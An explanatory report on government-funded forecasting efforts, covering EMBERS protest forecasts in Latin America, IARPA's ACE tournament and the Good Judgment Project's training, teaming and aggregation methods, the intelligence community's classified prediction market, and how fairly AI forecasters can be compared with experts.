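In June 2013 a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off Brazil's largest protests in recent history. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that EMBERS had successfully forecast both the rise and the fall in protests that month. IARPA's program page lists an article headlined "Brazil riots predicted by U.S. Intelligence Research Project". Two years later, however, Muthiah and colleagues wrote that EMBERS had missed the start of the protests but then forecast their growth and their spread between cities.

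About 68 percent of EMBERS's warnings in this period came from the planned protest model. Once the movement was under way, organizers announced marches in the press and on social media, and the software could find the announcements. On June 27, for example, about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near a stadium in Fortaleza during a Confederations Cup soccer match, and EMBERS had issued a warning the day before. That warning could have helped the police prepare for the match, but not a minister who wanted to know in May whether raising fares was dangerous.

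EMBERS did better in Venezuela in early 2014, when people were protesting against crime, inflation and shortages. Students joined in large numbers after an attempted rape on a campus in San Cristóbal. EMBERS detected some of the first calls to protest there and correctly forecast that students would take part and that the protests would turn violent. It also closely tracked the national surge that followed. In March the planned protest model alone matched 69 percent of Venezuelan protests, with 99 percent precision and an average lead time of 2.9 days. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues attributed the weaker results in Brazil to protests there being more spontaneous.

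In one of the Venezuelan warnings, EMBERS forecast a violent protest in Caracas on February 18, 2014, based partly on an article published the day before. The software's summary for analysts mentioned a march to the Interior Ministry planned for the 18th. It also misdated a statement President Nicolás Maduro had already made, placing it on December 16, ten months in the future.

### Forecasting announced protests

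Most of the protests that EMBERS had to forecast had been announced in advance. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues examined the background of 288 protests and found that organizers or the media had announced 225 of them, or 78 percent. Only 49 were clearly spontaneous. The official lead time ran until a newspaper reported that a protest had happened, so EMBERS could "beat the news" by using an earlier article about the planned protest in the same newspaper.

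The team reasonably replied that large protests are usually planned, because organizers can't gather thousands of people without telling them when and where to come. They added that finding those announcements across ten countries and several languages is more work than an analyst could do by hand. But finding announcements is different from warning that unrest is about to break out in a country that seems calm.

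Muthiah and colleagues distinguished planned and regularly recurring protests, which EMBERS could forecast, from spontaneous ones, where the grievance is known but the timing isn't. To forecast spontaneous protests, a system would have to identify which events will set off a protest. They left that to future research. They thought it might be impossible to forecast the beginnings of truly unforeseen events, such as the rise of Islamic State.

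EMBERS was also tested on 13 surges, each a month when one country had far more protests of some kind than the previous three months would suggest. It correctly forecast more of these protests than the simple model did, but the simple model based its forecasts on those same three months, so it was almost bound to fail. A good monthly total also doesn't show that EMBERS forecast a surge before it began. One of the 13 surges was in Brazil in June 2013, and EMBERS missed its start.

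The researchers also tested what each type of source contributed. When they removed social media, recall fell by 33 percent, but precision rose by 79 percent and lead time by 30 percent. Removing news and blogs cut lead time by 55 percent and recall by 14 percent, but raised precision by 35 percent. Social media thus helped EMBERS find more protests but added many false warnings, while the longer notice came from news and blogs. The exact figures may not apply to the final system, because precision can rise by 79 percent only if it starts at 56 percent or less, and EMBERS achieved 87 percent in the program's third year.

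Later research also casts doubt on how much advance warning Twitter offers. *Study of Manifestation of Civil Unrest on Twitter* (2021), which covered 42 countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, found clear signs of unrest in tweets during events but few beforehand.

### Broken feeds and later programs

Small changes could impair EMBERS's forecasts. In early 2015 the team switched to new software for reading dates. It did not support Portuguese, so the developers translated its Spanish rules, but the translated rules could not interpret some phrases, such as "catorze dias" (fourteen days). When about a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff that March, EMBERS picked up the start of the protests but missed their sudden growth. The team later fixed the Portuguese rules with help from language experts. In December 2014 EMBERS had also missed the size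 of a one-day surge in protests in Mexico, partly because it did not recognize the hashtag #1DMx as meaning December 1.

Other problems were outside the team's control. EMBERS depended on data from companies such as Twitter and Facebook, which could withdraw access. Grill recounts that Geofeedia and Media Sonar, two firms selling social media monitoring tools, lost their access after the American Civil Liberties Union criticized the use of such tools to track Black Lives Matter protesters. A source can also become unreliable while remaining available. For its disease forecasts, EMBERS used Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and became a well-known example of a failed big-data forecast.

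Grill's larger criticism was that such research treats protest as a risk to governments and businesses and almost entirely leaves out the protesters' point of view. Muthiah and colleagues accepted that governments could abuse the system, but argued that it could also help governments understand what citizens want and respond before people felt they had to march. If a government did respond and the organizers called off a protest, EMBERS's accurate warning would count as a false alarm.

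The team added seven countries in the Middle East and North Africa in July 2014, and formal testing ended in March 2015. Grill complains that researchers in this field seldom release the data needed to check their results. This program was a partial exception because its record of protests and its scoring handbook are public, as Reed notes in *Open Source Indicators Project*. Compiling that record was the most labor-intensive part of the work, and the EMBERS team was looking for ways to automate it. Automation would save money but make the test less independent, since software that misreads a newspaper could make the same mistake in both the forecast and the record.

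IARPA also started a program called Mercury to test whether automated analysis of classified intercepts of foreign communications could produce better forecasts than public data. IARPA's *Mercury* cites Open Source Indicators as evidence that unrest can be forecast from public data, but adds that the relevant data are often late, inaccurate or secret.

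## The ACE tournament and the Good Judgment Project

While Virginia Tech was building fully automated software to forecast protests, another IARPA program was testing how accurate human judgment could become. Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which ran from 2011 to 2015, paid five research teams to recruit volunteers, ask them for probabilities and combine the answers. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

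*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier study by Tetlock in which 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But Tetlock had promised them anonymity, so they had little to gain from being right, whereas ACE volunteers saw their scores and competed for places on a leaderboard.

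### A contest scored every day

IARPA chose about 100 questions a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 1, 2012, and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the 199 questions from the first two years. The questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 102.

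Every day, each ACE team sent its current probabilities to an independent evaluator, who scored them with the 0 to 2 version of the Brier score once the outcomes were clear. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the teams competed against each other and against the unweighted average of a benchmark group's forecasts. The aim was to beat existing methods by more than 50 percent. IARPA also set goals for particular years, and Tetlock and colleagues report that the average forecast of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters beat the fourth-year goal in the second year.

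The Good Judgment Project started with 2,246 volunteers, who had to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Those who answered at least 25 questions were paid $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. Because people could choose their questions, they could have raised their scores by answering only easy ones. The project prevented this by giving them their group's average score on every question they skipped, so answering a question helped their score only if they beat that average. The researchers left these filled-in scores out of their analyses and compared people's results on the same questions.

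### How large the lead was

Figures for the project's lead vary, partly because they use different comparison groups. Tetlock and colleagues compared the project with the simple average of forecasts from their own volunteers who had worked alone without training. Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* used IARPA's official control group instead. Kokotajlo (2019) cites the book's figures in the review *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* and takes "60 percent better" to mean a Brier score 60 percent lower.

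| Reported by | Compared with | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues | Average of the project's untrained solo volunteers | 60% |
| Tetlock and colleagues | The other teams | 40% |
| *Superforecasting* | Official control group, year 1 | 60% |
| *Superforecasting* | Official control group, year 2 | 78% |
| *Superforecasting* | University rivals | 30–70% |
| *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* | Unweighted average of the benchmark group | About 70% |

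All these figures come from the project or the government that paid for it, but the independent scoring makes them fairly trustworthy. The leads over rival teams are harder to interpret. Four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough volunteers, so the contest partly measured how well each team could run a website that attracted them. IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, and the project then competed only against control groups, analysts and benchmarks. Tetlock also reported a lead of 25 to 30 percent over a prediction market for intelligence analysts who had classified information.

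Kokotajlo illustrates the scores with two hypothetical forecasters. One always gives 80 percent to the more likely answer, is right 80 percent of the time, and scores 0.32. The other gives 93 percent, is right 93 percent of the time, and scores 0.13. The average volunteer scored 0.30 and the best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.14, so the gap between them was about as large as the gap between the hypothetical forecasters.

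The project's combined forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 percent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 47 percent expected from guessing. Guessing is a weak benchmark, though. Someone who always predicted that leaders would stay in office and borders would stay quiet would probably also have done much better than chance, and the VIEWS conflict contests showed that "no change" can be hard to beat.

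### Training and teams

The project ran randomized experiments on its volunteers to test what made them more accurate. In the first year, it gave some of them 45 minutes of training in probability. They learned to start from comparable past cases, average several estimates where possible, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Others learned to build scenarios or received no training. The project also assigned volunteers to work alone, work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts, or discuss questions in online teams. In the second year, it kept the teams and the probability training, which had been more effective than scenario training, and put the first year's best performers in teams of their own.

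Mellers and colleagues reported these average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that were open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

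In the middle weeks, 45 minutes of training lowered the error by about 8 percent for people working alone and 12 percent for teams. Tetlock and colleagues and the government case study both give a similar figure of roughly 10 percent. In the second year, the effect was statistically clear only in the middle weeks, perhaps because some people in the "no training" group had taken the scenario course the year before.

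The most useful part of the training may have been the advice to look at comparable cases. The project asked trained volunteers to mark which principles they used for each forecast. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a companion to Kokotajlo's review, reports that forecasts marked "comparison classes" averaged 0.17, while those marked with the next-best principle averaged 0.26. However, volunteers chose when to use each principle. They may have looked for comparable cases mostly when there were plenty to find, and such questions are probably easier.

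Teams helped more than training did. In the middle weeks, their members' errors were about 20 percent lower than those of people working alone. Estimates for the whole tournament range from about 10 percent, in *Forecasting Tournaments*, to 23 percent, in Tetlock's book. Seeing other people's forecasts helped less than talking to them. In the middle weeks of the first year, untrained volunteers had error scores of 0.40 alone, 0.39 when they could see the crowd's forecasts, and 0.33 in teams. Members of more accurate teams shared news articles and questioned each other's reasoning. They had also received lessons in how to criticize constructively and maintain standards of evidence, so the result may not apply to an ordinary committee.

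### What made superforecasters better

After the first year, the project put 60 top performers, five from each experimental group, into five teams of 12. These teams then beat every other group by a wide margin. Their error was about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams halfway through a question, and less than half as large in the last week.

If the superforecasters' first-year success had been luck, they would have fallen back toward the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that, as a group, they did not fall back in either of the next two years. Individual rankings changed more, though about 70 percent kept their superforecaster status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo, compared with the 2 percent expected if the ranking were random. Across all the volunteers, the correlation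 between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, so a group of top scorers would normally keep only about two-thirds of its lead. Since the superforecasters kept all of it, something in their second year probably made them better.

Superforecasters may have done better because they put in more effort. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* adds that they were more likely to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. The flattering title may have helped too. The project did not randomly assign half of its top performers to stay in ordinary teams, so its results can't separate the effects of talent from those of better teammates and extra work. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged this and planned further experiments, such as telling ordinary forecasters that they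 had exceptional promise. An agency that identified its best analysts but didn't change their teams or workloads might therefore see a smaller benefit.

### Frequent, small updates

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined which traits and habits correlated with accuracy among 743 volunteers who took part in both years. How often people updated their forecasts had the strongest correlation with the Brier score, at −0.49. Lower Brier scores mean less error, so people who updated more often tended to be more accurate. The correlations were −0.30 for working in a team, −0.22 each for intelligence and political knowledge, and −0.17 for training.

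Part of this advantage comes from keeping up with the news. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared. People who failed to update scored worse, especially if they had started out certain. Forecasts of 100 percent were right about 90 percent of the time in the last fifth of the period a question was open, but only about 70 percent in the first fifth.

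The size of the updates also mattered. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined more than 400,000 forecasts that people made without seeing anyone else's. The best forecasters made frequent, small changes. Weaker ones tended to re-enter their first answer, or to change it rarely and by a lot. The study measured the average size of each person's changes, so a forecaster who went from 25 percent to 45 and then to 9 would have moved by 20 and 36 points, for an average of 28.

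Forecasters who made small updates owed their advantage to better first forecasts, which needed less correction, so their success doesn't mean that analysts should react less to news. Someone who starts at 10 percent when the evidence supports 60 should make a large change. The project also did not assign anyone to make small updates. Its closest test was the training experiment. The researchers reported in Scientific American that people randomly assigned to training later made smaller, more frequent updates and were more accurate, but training could have improved their first forecasts, leaving them with less to correct.

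Analysts' updating habits are more useful for finding talent than their accuracy records, because a manager can see within weeks how an analyst revises forecasts but can't measure accuracy until the questions are settled.

### Markets against polls

ACE also tested whether to collect forecasts through a market or a poll. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes an experiment in which the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities in polls, alone or in teams. They forecast 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings and poll participants on Brier scores.

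The market price beat the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once an algorithm weighted the forecasts and adjusted the combined probability. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, when early warning is most valuable. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Tetlock said that in theory markets should "always win".

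An organization would thus do better with a team poll if it can keep records and fit an algorithm, and with a market if it plans to take a plain average. The result may depend on who takes part, because *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) studied "sub-elite" forecasters, a group that excluded the superforecasters.

When forecasters talk to each other, they become individually more accurate, but their errors become less independent. The team polls did best even after aggregation, so sharing information seems to have helped the forecasts more than the loss of independence hurt them, at least on these questions.

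### The algorithm

The project's largest single gain came from its aggregation algorithm, which Tetlock and colleagues estimate improved accuracy by 35 percent over an unweighted average. They estimate gains of about 10 percent each from training and from better working environments, such as teams and markets. A later chapter by Mellers and colleagues reports that the same basic aggregation rule beat the alternatives in all four years.

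The algorithm first weighted each person's latest forecast, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to those from people who had been accurate or had put in more effort. One version also used expertise and psychological test results, according to a description quoted in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*.

Next it averaged the forecasts as log-odds. These are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes ln 3, about 1.10. On this scale, moving from 98 to 99 percent is a much bigger step than moving from 50 to 51. This makes sense because the first move halves the chance of being wrong. Finally, the algorithm multiplied the average by a constant, a, and turned the result back into a probability:

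L = w₁ × ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ × ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

combined probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−aL))

Here the p's are the individual forecasts and the w's are their weights, which add up to 1. Suppose three people with equal weights say 70, 75 and 80 percent. Their log-odds are 0.85, 1.10 and 1.39, which average 1.11, or about 75 percent. Multiplying this average by a constant of 1.5 gives 1.67, or about 84 percent, which is a more confident forecast than any of the three people gave.

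This can be right because each forecaster may know something the others don't. Suppose three people each start at 50 percent, and each finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70 percent. Someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3, and get about 12.7 to 1, or 93 percent, but the average of the three forecasts is still 70 percent. In this case the correct constant is 3, the number of people. If all three had read the same report, 70 percent would be the right answer and the constant should be 1. Real groups usually fall in between, so the project estimated the constant from past results. For a group that is overconfident even on average, the best constant is below 1, which pulls the forecast toward 50 percent.

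Extremizing makes forecasts worse when the constant is too high for the group or the question. In the example, moving from 75 to 84 percent improves the Brier score by about 0.07 if the event happens, but worsens it by about 0.29 if it does not. The change improves the average score only if such events happen more than about 80 percent of the time. An unnamed expert told AI Impacts that newer data suggested the method's success in the tournament was a fluke, since it should usually bring small gains and occasionally big losses. One anonymous opinion is weak evidence against four years of results, but those results came from one tournament with similar questions each year. A constant that worked for the tournament's thousands of scattered volunteers could be much too high for analysts who share an office and a set of sources.

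### Less noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers examined why training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters had worked. Their BIN model separates three ways forecasters can differ. Bias is a consistent lean, such as giving every event too high a probability. Information is the part of a forecast that tracks what will happen, so that events that occur get higher probabilities than those that don't. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when someone gives 60 percent in the morning and 75 percent in the afternoon on the same evidence.

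Noise reduces accuracy even when it cancels out on average. Suppose the evidence supports a 70 percent chance, and three people say 55, 70 and 85 percent. They have no overall bias, but their expected Brier score averages 0.45, which is worse than the 0.42 they would get if they all said 70.

The researchers estimated the three parts by comparing forecasts for events that happened with forecasts for events that didn't. Much of the improvement from each of training, teamwork and selection came from reducing noise. A good part of superforecasters' advantage came from making fewer random errors with the evidence they had, rather than from seeing things that others missed.

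Averaging many people's forecasts also cancels noise, so a method that makes each analyst less noisy should help most when an official relies on one or two analysts, and less when an agency already averages hundreds of forecasts. Similarly, AI Impacts reports that the project's algorithm greatly improved the forecasts of ordinary volunteers but did little to improve those of superforecasters.

### What the tournament did not test

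One of the project's worst misses came on a question about whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea between September and December 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about what a constant forecast of 15 percent would earn, and untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31.

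A low forecast was reasonable, so the wording of the question matters more than the miss. An official who asks about lethal clashes in those waters probably wants to know whether navies might start fighting, and a killing during a fishing arrest is weak evidence of that. This mismatch is a drawback of using only questions that an evaluator can settle without argument.

IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 percent, according to Kokotajlo. This made the contest informative, because nobody could do well just by dismissing unlikely events. But it means a superforecaster's record is little help in deciding whether to trust their estimate that a nuclear attack has a 1 percent chance rather than a 0.1 percent chance.

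The time horizons were also short. Across the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. That is a large gain in warning time, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast much further ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell toward chance at about five years, and AI Impacts quotes his view that nobody has shown an ability to forecast geopolitics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. A record on questions that closed within months is little help to a government deciding whether to build a submarine fleet.

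The volunteers also had different incentives from intelligence analysts. The Brier score penalizes a missed attack and a false alarm equally, but Mellers and colleagues point out that the two errors have different consequences for analysts. Critics accused analysts of missing signals before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which encouraged them to issue more warnings. After the mistaken judgment about Iraq's weapons, critics accused them of reading too much into thin evidence, which encouraged caution.

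Finally, the people in the tournament were unusual. They volunteered their free time, and some spent dozens of hours a week forecasting for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. The analysis of what made forecasters accurate covered only those who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, so its findings apply best to people who enjoy this kind of work. Analysts have relevant training and better access to secrets, but many were reluctant to give numerical forecasts that someone could score. According to the government case study, anonymity made them more willing to try.

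## The intelligence community's own prediction market

Intelligence analysts who could read secret reports traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which ran on the US government's classified network from 2010 to 2020. The Good Judgment Project's best method beat that market by about 35 percent. The best-known claim from the ACE tournament is that amateurs forecast world events about 30 percent better than these analysts, but most of the people behind the winning forecasts were not superforecasters, and the two sides combined their forecasts in different ways. Another study compared the market with analysts' written reports, which were hard to score because their forecasts were in words.

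### A market for people with clearances

IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence launched the market. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it. Only several hundred traded regularly, according to *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018). Traders bet points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The market closed after no agency took it over.

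A market with few traders has a practical problem, because someone who wants to buy may find nobody willing to sell. The ICPM therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. If n is the number of "yes" shares sold minus the number of "no" shares sold, and trading starts at 50 percent, then

price = 1 / (1 + e^(−n/b))

The organizer chooses b, which controls how far each purchase moves the price. With b at 100, a trader pays about 62 points for 100 "yes" shares, which return 100 points if the event happens, and the purchase moves the price from 50 to 73 percent. With b at 1,000, the same purchase moves it only to 52.5 percent. A low b lets one overconfident analyst swing the forecast, but a high b can prevent a handful of well-informed traders from moving it far enough.

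The formula was a sensible choice for a small crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that markets of this type were more accurate than markets where people trade only with each other, especially on questions that attracted little trading. However, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, argued in a comment on *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that prediction markets suit classified networks poorly because so few people can take part.

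### Where the 30 percent came from

The claim first appeared in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on November 1, 2013. The column cited an unnamed participant in the project as saying that its top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications. Later coverage simplified the claim. NHPR's *So You Think You're Smarter Than A CIA Agent* (2014) described 3,000 ordinary citizens with an internet connection who often out-forecast CIA analysts. Reason's *Crowdsourced Amateurs Outperform CIA at Predicting World Events* compared a pharmacist in her sixties and her fellow amateurs with an agency that had more than 20,000 employees and a budget of over $14 billion.

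People usually cite a later study for the claim. In 2015, Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and his colleagues compared the ICPM with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that both forecast between fall 2013 and early summer 2014. The market's average daily Brier score was about 0.23, and the project's best combined forecast scored about 0.15, or 34.7 percent lower using the unrounded scores.

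Ignatius could hardly have based his figure on these results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than 20 percent of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. They suggest he may have seen the previous year's results. Ruhl wrote that someone had leaked information about the tournament to Ignatius. No one has identified the data behind the original 30 percent, so readers can check only the later comparison.

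### One crowd, three results

The winning forecast in Goldstein's study came from an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, a version of the weighting and extremizing method that the project used throughout the tournament. It combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The study included no forecast from superforecasters alone, so it could not show whether superforecasters beat the analysts.

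*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by the consultancy Arb Research, drew attention to the study's other results:

| Forecasters | How their forecasts were combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | Prediction market | 0.23 |
| Project volunteers | Best algorithm | 0.15 |
| Project volunteers | Prediction market | About as accurate as the analysts' market |
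| Project volunteers | Plain average | Notably worse than the analysts' market |

The project's volunteers beat the analysts, tied with them or lost to them, depending on how the researchers combined the forecasts. Nobody knows how the analysts would have scored with the project's algorithm, because it weighted stated probabilities and the analysts traded shares instead. Arb concluded that the 35 percent lead came partly from the algorithm, and was 85 percent confident in its reading of the study.

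Goldstein's team had chosen the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, which usually makes the chosen method look better than it is. The effect was probably small here, since several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of the best one.

The scoring rule may also have helped the project slightly. A mean daily Brier score gives extra weight to early forecasts when an event happens soon, because the question then closes and there are fewer days to average over. Suppose a question runs for two days, with a 20 percent chance that the event happens on the first day and, if it does not, a 20 percent chance on the second. On the first morning, the probability of the event is 36 percent, but a forecast of about 47 percent has the best expected score. The project rewarded its poll participants on this measure, which gave them a reason to forecast higher than they believed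 on such questions, while neither market rewarded its traders that way.

Other differences could explain part of the lead. The project paid its volunteers in gift cards, and analysts may overweight secret information, as people in experiments tend to do. The market format may not be the main cause either. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that markets and team polls were statistically tied, while small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger, less select ones. This suggests that the algorithm gained from favoring people with good records, which an agency could also do with its own analysts.

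It is still striking that analysts with access to classified information did about as well in their market as volunteers following the news did in theirs. But the questions came from a public tournament, and intercepts may help more with questions such as how far a hidden weapons program has progressed. The analysts also weren't necessarily experts on what they were forecasting. Ruhl noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the ruble.

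### The correction

Arb made the same mistake in its first version, which said that superforecasters had beaten the intelligence community. A reader named Tim Oliver objected that the winning forecast came from a mixed pool. Arb decided to change the wording, and a Good Judgment representative later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. A 2017 paper by members of the project had also credited the result to superforecasters.

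Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accepted the correction and acknowledged that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They said they had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They defended the 34.7 percent figure as a comparison of methods and offered indirect evidence about superforecasters. In the tournament's fourth year, the project ran a prediction market for superforecasters only and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the ICPM the year before, so a superforecaster market might have beaten the ICPM too.

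That is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from different years and questions. It would also be weak evidence about the value of secret information. According to Kokotajlo, superforecasters beat the project's own market of uncleared volunteers by about the same margin. A similar lead over analysts could therefore be due to superforecasters being a selected group.

A fairer test would compare a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, combining each crowd's forecasts in the same way. Arb found only one such study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, in which the forecasters' advantage was about 3 percent.

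### Scoring written reports

Most analysts never traded on the ICPM. They put their forecasts in reports, usually in words rather than numbers, so Stastny and Lehner tested whether the market was more accurate than the reports. They used 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, covering more than 30 regions. The reports were respected and stated the shared view of experts from several agencies.

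The researchers picked forecasts and turned them into questions. In their fictional example, a report says with "moderate confidence" that a country will be at higher risk of widespread violence, and that one group might confront another's militia. The question becomes whether fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, including at least 10 on each side, before a set date. The final sample had 71 precise questions and 28 "fuzzy" ones that kept the original reports' looser wording.

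Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then acted as readers, though most questions went to only two or three of them. Each reader gave four probabilities for a question:

1. their own forecast before reading the report
2. the probability that the report implied
3. the probability that the report implied in light of events since its publication
4. their own forecast after reading

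The researchers compared the probabilities inferred from the reports with the market price on the day the reader answered. They measured absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, so a 70 percent forecast of an event that happens has an error of 0.30. The average error was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. The market's lead was slightly larger on the fuzzy questions than on the precise ones, so precise wording doesn't seem to have put the reports at a disadvantage.

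The market had access to newer information than the reports, because its questions were posted 13 to 237 days after a report's publication. But when readers took later events into account, the reports' error fell only to 0.394. If newer information explained the market's lead, one would expect the lead to grow with the delay. Instead, it was largest for questions posted soon after publication and almost disappeared for those posted after more than 50 days. The questions posted late may have differed in other ways, though, which weakens this evidence.

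The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. Their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions that two or more of them answered. Sherman Kent had found the same problem in the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia.

Neither the market nor the reports did well against a simple baseline. The study's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who gave every event a zero chance would have had an average absolute error of 0.18, far better than the market's, and a Brier score of about 0.18, roughly the same as the market's 0.188. But those forecasts would have given no warning of the events that did happen. The market gave six events a probability above 80 percent, and all six happened. Readers of the reports inferred a probability that high for five events, and three of them happened.

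### Mandel's objection

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argued that how accurate the reports appeared in the study depended mostly on who was reading them. The readers had written down their own forecasts just before they tried to infer the report's, and he doubted that they could easily set their own aside. The readers' own forecasts and the ones they inferred had a correlation of 0.52. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also interpreted the reports more accurately, with a correlation of 0.98, although that figure rests on only five people.

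He also calculated Brier scores that the original paper had not reported, on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Probability inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred from the report and later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

Before opening the reports, individual readers were about as accurate as a market with hundreds of active traders, so it is hard to credit the wisdom of crowds for the market's lead over the reports. The last figure, which would put the readers ahead of the market, may be an error. Mandel gives its standard deviation as 0.355, nearly the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. A standard deviation that high would require almost every forecast to be close to 0 or 100 percent, yet one of the few individual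 examples in the original study is a reader whose final forecast was 25 percent.

The original researchers replied that two sets of forecasts about the same events will correlate even if nobody is biased. They compared each reader's own forecasts with other readers' interpretations of the same reports, which those forecasts could not have influenced. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when the forecasts and interpretations came from the same reader. By their rough estimate, the readers' own opinions explained about 12 percent of the variation in their interpretations (0.43² − 0.26²). They added that they had measured how readers understood the reports and had never claimed to recover what the reports' writers believed.

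This reply answers part of the objection. Officials act on what a report seems to mean, so the risk of misreading is a drawback of writing forecasts in words. But an agency deciding whether to replace its experts with a market needs to know whether the experts' judgment was wrong or only their wording was unclear, and the study can't show which. If the problem was only wording, writing more clearly would be a much cheaper remedy than a new market.

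The reports also had value beyond their forecasts. Readers who moved their own forecast toward the one in a report became more accurate in only 72 of 153 cases, while those who moved away from it became more accurate in 32 of 37. Stastny and Lehner suggest that the readers who moved away had learned from the report's account of what was driving events and drawn a better conclusion from it than its writers had.

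### Fair tests of AI against experts

Samotin and colleagues describe the tournament's forecasts as more accurate than the ICPM's, and the ICPM's as more accurate than those in traditional reports. Together, the two results don't show that volunteers beat the government's best analysis by a wide margin, because the studies used different questions and scoring methods, and neither gave the volunteers and the report writers the same task.

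Mandel proposed a cleaner experiment. Individual analysts or small teams would answer a set of questions in their usual way, while traders forecast the same questions on the market. Some analysts would use the seven official phrases for likelihood and others would give numbers. Further trials would change one feature at a time to identify what caused any difference in accuracy. The effect of letting traders choose their questions would be worth testing this way, because analysts normally forecast what officials ask about, even when they have little useful to say.

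Such an experiment could include an AI system as another group of forecasters. Without that kind of control, the AI's result depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models of the time had better Brier scores than the human crowd but significantly worse scores than a group of expert forecasters.

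The information a forecaster is given matters as much as who it is compared with. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that on the market questions of ForecastBench, a public leaderboard, 442 entrants scored worse than the market price they were given. A system that sees the price can match the crowd by copying it, so its score shows skill only as far as it beats that price.

How forecasts are combined can also decide the result, as it did for the project's volunteers. Developers can run a language model many times on the same question, average the answers, and push the average toward 0 or 100 percent using a constant fitted to past questions. If that forecast beats a single analyst's, the model may have used better information, or the averaging may have removed noise that it would also remove from a group of analysts' forecasts. To tell which, an agency would have to collect numerical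 forecasts from several analysts and combine them in the same way.

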